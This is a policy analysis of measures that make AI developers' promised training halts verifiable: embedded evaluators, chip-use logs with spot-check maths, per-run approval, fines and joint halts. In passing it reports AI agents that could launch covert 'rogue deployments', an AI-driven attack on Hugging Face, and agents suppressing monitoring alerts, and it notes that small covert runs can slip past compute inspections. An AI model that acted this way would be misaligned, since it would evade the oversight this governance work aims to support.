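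| Measure | What it mainly changes | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Raises p | Working at Anthropic and OpenAI, on negotiated terms |
| Records of computing use | Raises p | Proposed |
| Approval before each run | Makes stopping the default when evidence is unclear | Proposed |
| Legal penalties | Raises L | In force in California and the EU, and from January 2027 in New York |
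| Reciprocal halts | Lowers C | Proposed |

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access to a developer's models, staff and records. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting a team of such evaluators with "employee-like access". He wanted the team to report incidents, assess training as well as finished models, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

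Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks arise during internal use. It is also too late to check a halt, since someone who tests a finished model in June can't tell whether its developer stopped training it for two weeks in March.

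#### The pilot at four developers

METR tried a lighter arrangement before either pledge. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared private information about how they used and monitored AI. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March and looked at whole companies, so it could include models that no customer had seen. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make one highly robust against the companies' defences.

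The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But the companies could remove or anonymise their own private information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected these decisions.

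Any company could also leave the pilot without an announcement before it approved the use of its information. With that option, the arrangement would not work as a check on halts, because a developer that had secretly resumed training could withdraw, and readers of the report on the other three companies would not learn that there had been a fourth.

#### What Anthropic and OpenAI have granted

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (NDTV) is the source for METR's terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is the main source for Apollo Research's.

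| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Offices, company hardware and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and some staff |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI must join in before substantive talks with staff it has not pre-approved |
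| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to expand access over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says it falls short of Altman's pledge.

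The published tasks of OpenAI's four assessors do not include checking whether halted work has stayed halted. Apollo is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developer. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run and plans a separate test of its monitoring. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Transluce will review tests of alignment after training. An evaluator who studies only one run may not notice that another has restarted.

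The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that working in a company's offices does little, on its own, to help investigators verify a halt. In the strictest halt of the year, OpenAI locked away the model that had driven most of the attack. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices but could not query the model, and they relied on OpenAI's word that its own researchers could not use it either.

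#### Secrecy and dependence on invitation

Developers worry that evaluators will leak valuable research. According to NDTV, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The worry has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information.

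Checking a halt requires much less information than judging a model's alignment. An evaluator only needs to know whether anyone has loaded the halted weights or restarted the run. A developer could agree in advance that the evaluator may publish one of three findings at any time: the halt is in force, it is not in force, or the evaluator cannot tell. None of these would reveal how the model works, and the third would stop a developer from hiding a breach by refusing access.

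Evaluators' dependence on the developer is harder to solve, because the developer chooses them and can decline to invite them back. Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first named evaluator, directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that assessors should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Nonprofits in talks with Anthropic about other pilots would use their own funding, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But evaluators that fund themselves still need the developer's permission to get access, though lawmakers could remove that dependence by requiring developers to grant it.

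Early evidence suggests that access produces information outsiders could not get before. In November, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Outsiders had previously depended on the companies for most such figures.

Evaluators may also affect H by changing the developer's estimate of the danger. Suppose an outside evaluator with the same logs had publicly put the chance of misalignment at 40% in the earlier dispute between the investigator and the head of the training team. The managers would have found it harder to accept the team head's estimate of 10% and carry on.

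### Records of computing use

An evaluator who wants to confirm that a large run has stopped could examine what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit set out a design for this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on how governments could enforce rules about large training runs. Adapted to one developer's halt, the method would work roughly as follows:

1. **List the chips.** Inspectors use sales and data-centre records to find out where the developer has large numbers of AI chips, whether owned or rented.
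2. **Declare the runs.** The developer reports every training run above an agreed size, with its location, number of chips and dates.
3. **Keep logs.** At intervals, the system stores a fingerprint of the model's weights. This is a short code calculated from the weights that doesn't reveal them, but would almost certainly be different if they changed.
4. **Make spot checks.** Inspectors choose chips and hours at random and ask what those chips were doing. The developer produces its records, and the inspectors repeat a small part of the computation to see whether it leads to the recorded fingerprint.
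5. **Compare the totals.** Inspectors add up the declared work and compare it with what the listed chips could have done. During a halt, every chip that had been training the halted model should be idle or have another job that the developer can account for.

The chance of catching a breach depends on its size. If a fraction *f* of the chips is secretly training and inspectors check *n* randomly chosen chip-hours, the chance that they miss the training altogether is

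(1 − f)ⁿ

If a developer with 100,000 chips announced a halt but kept 10,000 of them training, inspectors who checked 30 chips at random would miss the violation only about 4% of the time. If it kept just 1,000 training, they would miss it 74% of the time, and would need to check about 300 chips to bring that down to 5%. These figures assume that inspectors know about every chip and can tell whether a chip is being used for training.

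The method therefore works best for the largest runs. A developer could hardly continue a run the size of Astra's unnoticed, but inspectors could miss smaller runs, or runs at a site that isn't on their list.

Computing records can confirm that a large pretraining run has stopped more easily than they can confirm that nobody inside the company is using a dangerous model. A developer might stop training a misaligned model but let thousands of copies keep writing code for its successor. The logs would show inference, which looks much like serving customers unless inspectors can also see who sent the requests. RL training is also harder to distinguish from inference than pretraining is, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks.

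*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) recommends combining verification methods because any single one may fail. It describes six largely independent layers, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and arrangements that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. It also warns that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined cheating.

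Developers can object that detailed logs would expose their research plans and that new equipment would cost too much. Both objections are stronger against a worldwide system than against checking a single halt. OpenAI already tracks how it divides its GPUs and published figures on the shift away from Astra in August. An embedded evaluator could have compared those figures with the underlying records without any new hardware. Companies that rent out data centres could provide a second set of records, though they may not want to upset a tenant that pays them billions.

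### Approval before each run

Most promises to halt let training continue until someone shows that the trigger has been met. An approval rule would instead require the developer to justify each run before starting or continuing it. OpenAI proposed such a rule for frontier RL runs in September 2026.

OpenAI would require a safety case for each run. Safety-critical industries have long used such cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to decisions about developing AI systems as well as deploying them.

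The rule matters most when colleagues disagree. In the earlier example, the team head's estimate of 10% was low enough for the run to continue. If an approval rule allowed training only when the developer could show that the chance was below 5%, neither the team head nor the investigator could approve the run, and it would stop even if they still disagreed.

Such a rule also reduces C a little. A developer that knows a run needs approval in March can plan other work for its chips and staff in case approval comes late, which it has no time to do if the run is stopped without warning.

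It doesn't automatically raise p. A training run has no public launch like the one that exposed Google's missing model card, so outsiders wouldn't know that a safety case was missing. They would notice only if the developer registered each run with a regulator or evaluator before it began.

A developer that writes and approves its own safety case can also make mistakes in it, or favor the conclusion that suits it. For example, OpenAI's safety case for the run it stopped on 20 September rested on a false assumption about internet access. Writing assumptions down is still useful, because if one proves false, everyone has a definite reason to stop. A stricter rule would automatically withdraw approval whenever an important assumption proved false, and let someone outside the company decide whether to restore it.

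Amodei wants the law to require that outside decision. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposes that frontier developers assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

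Mowshowitz doubts that assessments and audits would have much effect unless someone specifies how good they must be, because a reluctant company could satisfy the wording without reducing the risk. This objection applies less to the waiting period, because an evaluator with access to internal systems could check whether researchers had used the model before a given date.

Anthropic's voluntary version lasts only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach dangerous capabilities, which he considers optimistic. Adding 14 days per generation would delay those capabilities by 12 weeks in total, while adding 60 to 90 days would delay them by roughly 12 to 18 months.

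The longer wait would be hard for one company to adopt alone because sixty days is longer than the typical lead of about seven weeks, although research with older models would continue in the meantime. That difficulty is a good reason to impose the wait on every frontier developer by law. Diario TI also reports that Anthropic presents its voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The company could therefore end them without breaking its word, so R is close to zero.

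### Legal penalties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of a voluntary safety framework into a legal duty. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that models get around oversight. The law's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold that New York's RAISE Act shares, according to Lawfare.

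The fines are tiny next to the sums at stake. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $1.3 billion a week.

| Law | Maximum fine | How long a developer takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes at Anthropic's rate |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | About 8 or 24 minutes at Anthropic's rate |
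| EU, AI Act | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | About 11 days at the previous year's average rate |

By the earlier rough estimate, a two-week halt of all Anthropic's research computing would cost about $630 million. Even if the state were certain to detect a secret breach, deterring it through fines alone would take more than 600 maximum fines. If the chance of detection were 20%, the fines would have to total more than $3 billion.

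The maximum European fine is large enough to matter, but it is based on the previous year's turnover. If a company has grown tenfold since then, the fine equals only about one day of its current revenue. The Act also mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, so it is unclear how far it applies to a model used only for internal research. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is close to a promise to halt, backed by a regulator, although the company still makes the judgement. Meta refused to sign the code.

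#### A legal way out

SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking its framework but lets it rewrite the framework. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and explain it. The law therefore raises L but barely changes R, which makes an open revision more attractive than a secret breach. It may also encourage developers to promise less. OpenAI's legal framework covers internal use only in some cases involving models that circumvent oversight, though this is an important kind of misalignment.

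A notice period would make it harder for a developer to avoid a promised halt by rewriting the promise. If the developer had to announce any weakening of the promise 90 days in advance, it could not rewrite it in the week when a model met the trigger. The developer could still correct a badly designed rule, but it would have to halt in the meantime. A regulator could have the power to shorten the notice for urgent corrections.

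#### Detection and lawsuits

Fines also do little unless someone discovers the breach. Kwon and Casper found that California does not independently verify developers' summaries of internal use. The state does protect certain employees who report serious dangers, which may raise p more than the summaries do, because staff are the people most likely to notice that a halted run has restarted. But the strongest protections apply to employees whose work concerns safety risks, so an engineer who manages the chips may not qualify for them. Illinois is due to require outside audits from 2028, which could help if auditors may examine training records as well as company policies.

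A developer may stand to lose much more under general law than under the new statutes. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it had misled the public and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state calls these practices a public nuisance. If the claim succeeds, a court could control how a company develops models internally, whether or not its published framework promises a halt.

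The lawsuit could also make developers less open. It relies partly on OpenAI's own reports, including one that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. OpenAI says the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. A rival that has disclosed less might conclude that silence is safer. Courts and regulators could weaken the incentive to stay silent by being more lenient with developers that disclose problems promptly and by treating concealment as a separate offence.

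### Reciprocal halts

A joint halt makes the promise easier to keep, while the measures so far make it harder or more expensive to break. In the earlier example, a joint halt reduced the loss from halting from 10 units to 3 because neither company fell behind the other.

Leading AI developers have signed joint statements but have not agreed to a halt. They signed a joint letter on "pacing the frontier" in August 2026. In September, several of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its embedded assessments. The accord may help companies check one another later, but it doesn't commit any of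 them to stop when the others do.

Amodei's plan goes further, calling for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes one possible system of checkpoints, in which a developer whose model reached a defined level of capability would have to show that the model had certain safety properties before advancing it further or deploying it. If the same rule applied to everyone, a developer that stopped at a checkpoint would know that its rivals had to stop there too.

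Competition law is an obstacle to a joint halt, because rivals that agree to delay their products can look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. A government could grant a narrow exemption for agreements about safety, with a regulator present to ensure the companies did not also discuss prices or customers.

Political support for a halt is uncertain. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese response called Amodei's plan a Cold War tactic. Any company or country outside an agreement could gain ground while its members waited. The few leading developers would lose less ground to outsiders in a short halt than in a long one, and they could end the halt if an outsider came close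 to catching up. Outside verifiers would also have to confirm that this was happening, since otherwise any member could claim that a hidden rival was about to overtake it.

Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's call, described a less demanding form of cooperation. According to Outlook India, he said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment. Rivals could check compliance with little more than an internet connection and an account, and each company could still use its models for research. But a misaligned model would still be running inside the company that built it.
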